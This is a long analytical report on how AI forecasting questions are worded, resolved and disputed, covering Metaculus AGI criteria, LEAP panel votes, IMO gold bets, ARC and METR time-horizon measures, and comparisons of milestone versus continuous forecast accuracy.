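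The definition of extinction can't explain this difference, but the response scale and the list of examples changed together. People who think extinction is very unlikely, but have no particular number in mind, may choose one that looks small, such as 5 on a scale from 0 to 100. On a "1 in X" scale, they can easily write a million or a billion. Someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike may also start from those odds and ask whether extinction is more or less likely. A survey with four groups could separate the two effects by using each scale with and without examples.

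Neither median is obviously the better estimate. The percentage format makes tiny probabilities awkward to express, while examples of rare accidents suggest that the answer should be tiny. The difference between the medians greatly affects any calculation of expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

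Bouchard cites the result as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. Murphy agrees that framing matters but sees this case mainly as a problem with measuring very low probabilities. Murphy seems right. Answers below 5% can differ by a factor of a million, but if a forecaster thinks a milestone is 50% likely, a change of format can at most double her answer. She would also probably find "1 in 2" as natural as "50%".

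The response format can therefore matter more or less than the definition, depending on the range of probabilities and the unit. The two extinction medians differed by only five percentage points, while the HLMI and FAOL forecasts for 2037 differed by roughly 20. In the AI Impacts date questions, changing the answer format moved the median by 17 years, a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. But for rare catastrophes, the format can matter more than any plausible change of definition.

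Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP includes tests of framing and of the conditions under which people answer, and that the institute would share more about them. Such tests are the right way to settle the argument about the scenarios because, as Bouchard points out, the answers to a single version can't show how much its wording matters.

### A majority vote on AGI

The AGI question the Forecasting Research Institute put to LEAP in April and May 2026 also depends on a vote. Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that a system meeting the institute's definition exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did.

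This avoids the main problem with the scenario question, because people gave the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote. But their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of a majority before 2100 at 80%. The other 20% includes futures in which AGI never arrives, or arrives but most panellists don't accept that it has. For example, someone might give 80% because she is 89% sure AGI will arrive in time and 90% sure the panel would then recognise it.

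The median years, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, exclude the 20% of cases without a majority, so the overall chance by those years is about 40%. Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 on the same condition, or about 20% overall. A reader who thinks experts see a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 will therefore expect it earlier than the experts' forecasts imply.

Waiting for a majority has the opposite effect, because panellists may take time to accept that a system meets the definition. If they need three years, a vote in 2050 implies that the system existed in 2047. The delay could be longer, because panellists who disagree about existing systems may also disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In 2025, some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which Bouchard considered nearly AGI. The majority rule prevents a few holdouts from delaying the result, but the date still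 depends on when most of the panel is convinced.

Forecasters also have to guess who will vote. Karger and colleagues describe LEAP as a three-year survey, so a panel that votes in 2050 will probably be made up mostly of new people. They may be used to far better AI and expect more of anything called AGI. The definition partly guards against this by comparing the system with professionals' performance in 2025, but panellists in 2050 may find it hard to judge how good that performance was.

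## Why do forecasting questions about AI milestones end in dispute?

The Forecasting Research Institute will let a panel vote on whether AGI has arrived, because experts may never agree. Metaculus tried to avoid such disagreement in its best-known AI question by replacing "general intelligence" with four tests. Nearly seven years later, people still argue about how many of those tests AI has passed.

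### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on 18 January 2020. An earlier title referred to "artificial general intelligence". The author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist who co-founded the platform. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces his rules, under which a single AI system must pass all four tests:

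| Test | Requirement | Model credited with passing |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass the kind of test that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as Winogrande | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
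| *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game | Explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen | None |

The system must also be "unified", meaning it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out a bundle of specialist programs. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

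The last column of the table comes from a post by Stefan Schubert that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, shared in March 2026. According to the post, only the game criterion was still unmet. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported the exchange but misstated two of the criteria, giving the SAT requirement as 75% accuracy and the game as something like Breakout or Space Invaders.

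The list names three different models, so it doesn't show that any one system has passed all three tests. A recent model probably could, but each claim is open to challenge.

A Winograd schema is a sentence in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, a test made up of similar sentences, and that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. GPT-3 was well short of the required 90%, but newer models should reach it. GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit of ten SAT exams in its training data, because AI companies rarely disclose that data.

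The Turing test is the most doubtful of the four. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, argues that it is the hardest because the judges actively look for weaknesses. In the 2018 finals, each bot talked with four judges for 25 minutes each and had to fool half of them to win silver. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used five-minute conversations in their experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed for human.

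Even a perfect imitation of a person would sometimes fail the Loebner test. If all four judges can only guess, the bot fools at least two of them 69% of the time. "Reliably" therefore can't mean "every time", but the rules don't specify what success rate would count.

Passing also requires a system to hide what it can do. Steve Worswick, who built the bot that won bronze in 2018, pointed out that a bot which knows the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Commercial chatbots usually say that they are AI, and they refuse some requests in a recognisable way. A company might therefore have a capable enough model but never build a version that would pass. It might also never build a chatbot that plays the Atari game, because nobody needs one.

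### Why the forecast date moved later

Mollick also noted that Metaculus users expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT, which seems odd if AI had passed three of the four tests. When someone opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median stood at 18 October 2025. These are some later medians for that question and for Metaculus's stricter one on "general AI":

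| When Metaculus users made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast for a milestone can move later simply because time passes without the milestone being reached. In June 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance of weakly general AI by November 2025, 50% by February 2027 and 75% by December 2029. Linear interpolation between those dates puts about 36% of the probability before June 2026. A forecaster who learned nothing that year except that the question was still open would discard that 36% and rescale the rest, which would move the median to early 2029. The actual median on Metaculus in June 2026 was earlier, at June 2028. Forecasters may well have become more confident about AI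 over the year, even though their median moved 16 months later.

The calculation overstates the shift, because the question can resolve to a date that has already passed. The resolution date is the first on which somebody publicly described "the system (subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria) and its capabilities". Suppose a company released a model in September 2026, and somebody showed in December 2027 that it could finish the Atari game. The question might resolve to either month, depending on whether "its capabilities" includes the game. In the second half of 2026, when both questions were still open on Metaculus, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 23 September 2026. Some of them may have been thinking of a model that already existed.

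### The stricter question needs a robot

The question on "general AI" also has four criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. They are meant to be possible for at least some people, rather than easy for a typical graduate. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio. It must solve interview-level programming problems with 90% accuracy on the first try. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

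The robot requirement probably explains much of the gap between the two dates. It also means that a system able to do every office job might not count. Conversely, a system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to run a project for a month, because every test is short.

Errors in a benchmark may make one criterion impossible to meet. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology perfectly might still score below the required 75% in that subject.

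Matthew Barnett's stricter question removed some of the ambiguity in Aguirre's. A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the robot, so nobody has to decide what "reliably" means. The committee can also vote without waiting for a disputed claim, because its vote is one of three separate ways to resolve the question.

Some people doubt that even the criteria in Metaculus' strong AGI question amount to AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that it is too weak at 76%. This is little evidence about AI, because only seven people had traded and the market depends on whether its creator "feels comfortable" calling the system that meets the criteria AGI. But there is a real risk that the question will resolve yes and hardly anyone will accept that AGI has arrived.

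### When the test or the definition disappears

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots that last ran in 2019, without its usual judges. Aguirre wrote his question a few months later, when nobody could win the medal it mentions any more. The question can still be answered because the system only has to pass a test "of the type" that would win the medal.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) depended on the contest still awarding that medal, which no longer existed. The question opened in September 2021 and was due to run until 2025, but Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" after about a month. The five people who had made forecasts gave a median of July 2031, and they may have had sensible views about chatbots.

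Looser wording such as "of the type" gives people more to argue about, but it also kept one question resolvable after the exact version no longer was.

A definition can also disappear while the organisation behind it carries on. In April 2025, OpenAI removed "persuasion" from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. This voided a forecasting question about the level OpenAI's models would reach in that category that year. Any question that uses a company's categories is partly a forecast of whether the company will keep them.

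The same thing happened to Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*. Its creator had relied on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had declared AGI. This was a clever test because the word had legal and financial consequences. In October 2025, the companies changed the agreement so that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. One trader complained that "we're betting on how some mod will interpret" what the creator had meant, or would have meant if he had known about the change.

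### Who gets to say that AGI has arrived?

Questions about announcements look easier to settle than questions about capabilities, because anyone can read a press release. Metaculus' question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved to "no" without much difficulty, but the matter was harder to settle the next year.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, company president Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. When asked whether the model marked the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model."

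One market on Polymarket, a site where users bet real money, pays out if OpenAI announces before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, so the result depends on what counts as an announcement. In early June 2026, its odds implied a 12% chance, and traders had bet about $78,000. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the market's rules a C for clarity because they depend on a consensus of news reports and include no way to break a tie.

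A trader who bet on "yes" could argue that the company's president said it at the launch and that the headline attributes "the AGI era" to OpenAI. A trader who bet on "no" could reply that a personal belief isn't a company announcement, and that a company that leaves the decision to its users hasn't announced anything. The second argument seems only slightly stronger. A "yes" share bought at 12 cents pays a dollar if the first argument wins, so traders have a strong incentive to argue.

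Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA to settle such disputes. An approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone challenges it. If the dispute continues, people who hold UMA's digital token vote on it. Those voters can also bet on Polymarket, so some may have a stake in the result.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang credited OpenAI's model and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. Huang sells those chips, so his post also promotes his own product. The post can't settle a question about what OpenAI announces, but it might well settle one about whether "a major AI lab" has claimed AGI, if the person resolving it considers Nvidia a lab and counts claims about another company's model.

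Another forecasting question tries to avoid this problem by relying on someone with no commercial interest in the answer. It depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. That is easy to check, and Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades. However, he might use a stricter definition than most people, or never comment, so forecasters have to predict how he will use the term as well as the state of AI.

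A larger group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required "industry experts" to agree that it had been reached. One user refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, a trader took AGI to mean human level in everything but wasn't sure whether this meant the average human or the best one. Changing the judges can't resolve that ambiguity, because any judge would also have to guess which was meant.

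### A gold medal by 2025

The most famous bet on an AI milestone had clearer terms than any of these, but people still argued about it. In February 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote up his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this was at least twice as likely as Christiano did.

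Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* turned a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano into a market that would resolve to "yes" if either of them acknowledged a success. The rule was strange because Yudkowsky, who had predicted success more confidently, could resolve the market on his word alone. Requiring Christiano's acknowledgment would have been safer, since people rarely concede a bet too early.

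Christiano and Yudkowsky also had slightly different events in mind. Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad it took, while Yudkowsky meant that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The terms came partly from the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to publish their system before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and excluded it from his prediction.

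The market's original title used the phrase "by 2025", which could mean before 1 January 2025 or by the end of that year. Only the second reading included the July 2025 olympiad. On 25 July 2024, Manifold changed the title to "by the end of 2025". On the same day, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard at that month's olympiad, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. Under the earlier deadline, that olympiad was AI's last chance to win gold. The market's description had always included the 2025 olympiad, so the change did not hurt traders who had read it, but anyone who had bet on the title alone might have felt cheated.

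If DeepMind's systems had scored one more point at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, they would have reached gold and caused a much worse dispute. Students sit two sessions of four and a half hours each, but the systems took up to three days on some problems, and people had translated the problems into formal language for them. The prediction market's description mentioned the IMO Grand Challenge's "time controls etc.", so a strict judge would have rejected the gold, even though many newspapers would have reported it.

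Christiano had made a second prediction, about whether an AI would solve the olympiad's "single hardest problem". Because people can disagree about which problem is hardest, he decided in advance to use problem 6, unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he would use problem 3. Those were the topics in 2024. DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but failed on problem 3. It had solved the hardest problem by any ordinary standard, but not under Christiano's rule. He had seen this risk when he wrote the rule, saying he would prefer to pick the problem after seeing the test but that committing to a procedure seemed better.

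Early in 2025, traders argued about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by taking the 2024 olympiad paper. A trader called AdamK thought it should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman disagreed because the model did not exist before that olympiad. Christiano settled the matter by commenting that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Another trader then asked why the market ran until December if the contest was in July. The answer was that a company might build a system in time but announce the result months later.

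In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a hit for the prediction that an AI would win gold. The model worked within the students' time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, but it had hired former medallists to mark the answers. If OpenAI's had been the only gold, traders would probably have spent the rest of the year arguing about whether unofficial marking counted. As it was, the market closed on 9 December, almost five months after the contest.

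Gemini's gold did not meet the conditions of every forecasting question about an AI winning gold at the maths olympiad. The Grand Challenge remained unmet because Google hadn't published the system's code beforehand. Metaculus also asked when a "publicly-available" language model would win gold, and in October 2025 its forecasters still expected this to happen in July 2026. Each set of conditions is reasonable, and a newspaper could report the meeting of any of them as "AI wins gold at the maths olympiad".

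### One pass mark, two outcomes

Two Metaculus questions about the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, had the same threshold and almost the same title. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) resolved to 20 December 2024. *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 2026.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that a preview of its o3 model had scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. That run used about 172 times as much computation as a cheaper one, which scored 75.7%. Whether AI had passed 85% therefore depended on whether there was a cost limit.

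The answer also depended on the version of o3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later tested the version that OpenAI released to the public. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* quotes its scores on the original puzzles as 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, the model often failed to return an answer. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, neither the low nor the medium setting scored above 3%. From then on, a question about "ARC" that didn't name a version of the test had at least two possible answers.

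Only four people had forecast the question that resolved, and their median date of July 2026 was about 18 months too late. The error may reflect the question's wording rather than an underestimate of AI, because forecasters on the other question gave a similar date and the same announcement didn't prove them wrong. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could have had very different track records, depending on which question they answered.

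Later versions of the test have the same problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and lets it keep notes. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9%. A question with an 85% threshold could therefore resolve either way if it didn't specify the harness.

### How often do questions fail?

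Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. An annulled question closes without a result, and nobody earns or loses points. Bosse and colleagues had language models write 1,499 questions and hired a forecaster to check 100 of them. He annulled three, which implies a rate of about 4%. They take this as a sign that machine-written questions are at least as good as Metaculus's, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%.

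Both figures are probably too low for AI milestones. The machine-written questions were mostly about politics, markets and court cases, and all of them resolved within about three months. In all three annulments, the source that should have given the answer hadn't published it, and this has more time to happen when a question stays open longer. If a source has a 4% chance of disappearing each year, there is about a 25% chance that it will disappear before a seven-year question resolves.

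Counting annulments also misses disputed questions that eventually got an answer. The ARC question and the olympiad market both got one, so they would count as successes in these figures. A better measure would be how often two careful people reading the same criteria reach different answers.

Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an AI agent research 1,499 forecasting questions and decide how each should resolve, which gives a rough measure of how often such questions are open to dispute. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, or about 9%. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each of them disagreed with the third copy, which had a different version of the instructions, on 100 or more. So some of the disagreement came from the wording of the agents' instructions.

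### What would prevent the disputes?

Automated checks can catch some bad questions before anyone forecasts them. Bosse and colleagues had separate agents rate each draft question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and kept only those with top marks on all three. After they removed duplicates, about one in nine drafts remained. Human forecasters reviewed 149 of the remaining questions and still rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

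Automated resolvers are less useful once a dispute has started. The automated resolver made four mistakes on the 100 questions that the human checked. Two were plain errors, and in the other two it answered "yes" or "no" to a question that it should have annulled. The three agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, and all five annulments came from a different model that broke ties. Bosse and colleagues found that the agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the question's criteria allowed the source. This is a serious weakness for questions about AI milestones, because disputes over them are often about which evidence counts.

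A panel can use common sense when the written criteria fail. Many of the questions in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council", a group that would make a subjective judgement when the time came. This allows questions that no benchmark could settle. The drawback, as with LEAP's scenario question, is that forecasters have to predict how the panel will judge as well as what AI will do. It would help to name the members in advance and exclude anyone who has bet on the question or works for a company involved. Aguirre's rule does neither, although nobody has accused him of bad faith.

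Many of the disputes above had more ordinary causes, which question writers could have removed with a sentence. They can specify the version of the test, the harness and the maximum cost of a run. They can say whether the system must be public, and whether the date that counts is when somebody built it, announced it or proved what it could do. They can also name a substitute in case a test owned by someone else disappears.

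Each sentence added to a forecasting question closes a loophole, but it can also move the question further from what people wanted to know. Aguirre's cap of ten SAT exams in the training data was a sensible precaution against a model that had memorised the answers, but now nobody outside the AI companies can tell whether a model complies.

When a milestone has several criteria, it would be better to publish a separate question on each one alongside the combined question. If Metaculus had done this in 2020 with the four tests for weakly general AI, the Winograd question would probably have resolved by now, and the SAT question might have too. People could still disagree about the Turing test without delaying the other questions. Readers could also check how much the requirement to finish a 1984 video game was delaying the forecast date of September 2027 for "weakly general AI".

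## Are forecasts of continuous measures more accurate than forecasts of milestones?

Asking about each criterion separately, or replacing milestones with numbers, would make questions easier to settle but wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Forecasters have made large errors on both milestones and numerical measures, and in the recent scored forecasts about AI, the subject of the question seems to have affected accuracy at least as much as the format.

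### What forecasters missed in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI then achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
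|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The first three outcomes are values of continuous metrics. The fourth is a milestone, and participants forecast the year in which AI would reach it. For a score, "the outcome" must mean a range, presumably the score reached or anything higher. On that reading, well-calibrated forecasts would assign the outcomes an average probability of about 50% over many questions, because the result should fall in the upper half of a forecaster's distribution as often as in the lower half. Superforecasters assigned these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts assigned them 24.6%. Both groups expected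 slower progress than occurred, whether they were forecasting a score or a year.

Both groups gave the olympiad gold the lowest probability of the four, but this is weak evidence that milestone forecasts are less accurate. It is only one milestone, and anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics was likely to be wrong about both MATH and the olympiad. An earlier experiment also found large errors on MATH with a continuous question. Sarma and colleagues describe how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Scores on benchmarks such as MATH ended up in "the far right tail" of what AI experts and superforecasters had predicted.

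Other continuous forecasts in the XPT overestimated progress. Superforecasters gave a median of $4.50 per kilogram for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and experts gave $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year, superforecasters gave a median of 0.32 million tonnes and experts gave 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

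Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

This is probably the best evidence in the XPT for asking about continuous measures, because they have past trends that forecasters can extend, while an unreached milestone has none. But the comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which concern slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so it doesn't show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI scores. A forecaster who assumed no change would also have assigned olympiad gold a probability of zero.

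### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The XPT forecasts covered up to three years, during which ChatGPT and reasoning models appeared. In a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, participants forecast only about a year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the survey's 421 forecasters, most of whom came from AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

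| Measure | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
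| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and much better than those in the XPT. The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, though partly by luck. Just after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. According to the AI Futures Project, about a third of the forecasters had answered before the announcement. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the overall median less accurate.

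Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. Its article now gives 72.6%, which doubles the error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where some forecasters had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They were therefore predicting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, as people do when they forecast an announcement of AGI.

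A continuous format also doesn't stop people from giving impossible answers. RE-Bench's published limits imply a maximum average score of about 1.82, but some forecasts were higher. Epoch AI suspects that those forecasters hadn't considered the limit.

Revenue is a continuous measure, like a benchmark score, but the median forecast was 47% too low. This was partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' annualised revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, still far too low. Some people may also have confused annualised revenue, which scales up the latest rate to a full year, with the total for 2025, though only two of the 33 who explained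 their forecasts had clearly done so.

Even among continuous forecasts, which one was worst depends on how error is measured. The forecast of public concern about technology was too high by a factor of 3.2, while the revenue forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.9. But the forecast of public concern was off by just 1.4 percentage points, which seems small next to the 20-point error on Cybench.

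Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the outcome. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. These are percentages of forecasters, not questions, so one surprising outcome can make a whole group look overconfident.

The survey's yes-or-no questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The fourth question, about persuasion, was voided.

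The average Brier score for the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If OpenAI hadn't raised the chemical and biological level, the same forecasts would have scored 0.12, which is quite good. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters on. The risk levels also depend on a company's assessment of its own models, so these questions differ from the benchmark questions in more than format.

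The median AI Digest forecaster expected much faster AI progress than the XPT participants had, but this doesn't prove better judgement. The AI Digest forecasters already knew about ChatGPT, and most also knew about o3. Their forecasts also covered a shorter period, which made them easier to get right.

### Good scores on benchmarks don't validate a date for general AI

Half of the AI Digest forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and the group was about right on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project describes the conclusion that HLMI is therefore on track for 2030 as a naive reading. Forecasters who expected HLMI later did at least as well on the benchmarks, with an average score of 0.059, against −0.014 for those who expected it by 2030. That difference could easily be due to chance.

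Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for HLMI. Its example is Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their dates differ largely because they disagree about how benchmark results translate into real work, and a perfect record on FrontierMath wouldn't show which of them is right. The milestone's wording adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks the survey's definition of HLMI includes robotics, while the AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks.

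In the XPT, too, participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved short-term questions didn't hold noticeably different views about catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero.

### Two questions about one time horizon

LEAP came closer to comparing formats in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. One asked what the horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the other asked in which year a model would reach 8 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours and 2030 from experts, 3.5 hours and 2028 from superforecasters, and 3 hours and 2037 from the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

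On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the experts'. Reaching 8 hours would take another 1.4 doublings, which would happen by October 2026 at one doubling every 3.6 months, or by late February 2027 at one every seven months. Both dates are earlier than every group's median year.

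The measure's current value is harder to determine. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues report that the longest horizon in that update is 27 hours, but this is for a 50% success rate.

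A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours reaches an 80% horizon of 8 hours only if its 80% horizon is at least 30% as long as its 50% horizon. In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, a ratio of about 13%. If the same ratio held in November, the longest 80% horizon would be about 3.4 hours, which is what the experts predicted. This estimate is rough because the new tasks may have changed the ratio.

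Other estimates are much higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) shows a reconstruction from other benchmark scores that puts the longest 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. By that estimate, AI passed 8 hours earlier than any group expected. But the estimate is probably too high, because it is nearly as long as the 50% horizon that METR measured in November. Naam presents it as an example of how badly such charts overstate what AI can do in real work.

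Forecasts of this measure can also look wrong before the date they are for. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR and had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, she considered 24 hours much too low and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November measurement is 27 hours. On that evidence, her original forecast was better than her revised one, although she had also warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure further progress.

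LEAP's forecasts failed more clearly on an earlier continuous question. In late 2025, its experts predicted the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming. Their median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

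If those experts had instead named the year in which AI would reach 33%, their median answer would have been 2030, assuming they answered consistently. The same beliefs would then have produced an error of about five years instead of 19 percentage points. Readers would probably find the five-year error more embarrassing.

The score was coarse. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three. A forecast of 14% therefore meant about two correct answers.

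### What a fair test would need

None of these studies can show whether continuous questions get better forecasts than milestones. The XPT and the AI Digest survey used different formats for different subjects. LEAP used two formats for one subject but asked about different dates, so its answers aren't directly comparable. If LEAP had also asked for the probability of an 8-hour horizon by the end of 2026 and a full distribution of the horizon at that date, the two answers would have been about the same event.

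Larger collections of forecasts also make it hard to separate the effect of a question's format from the difficulty of its subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, where forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But question writers tend to choose a format that suits the subject. If they ask for a yes or no about elections and a number about inflation, a difference in accuracy between the formats may only mean that one subject is easier to predict.

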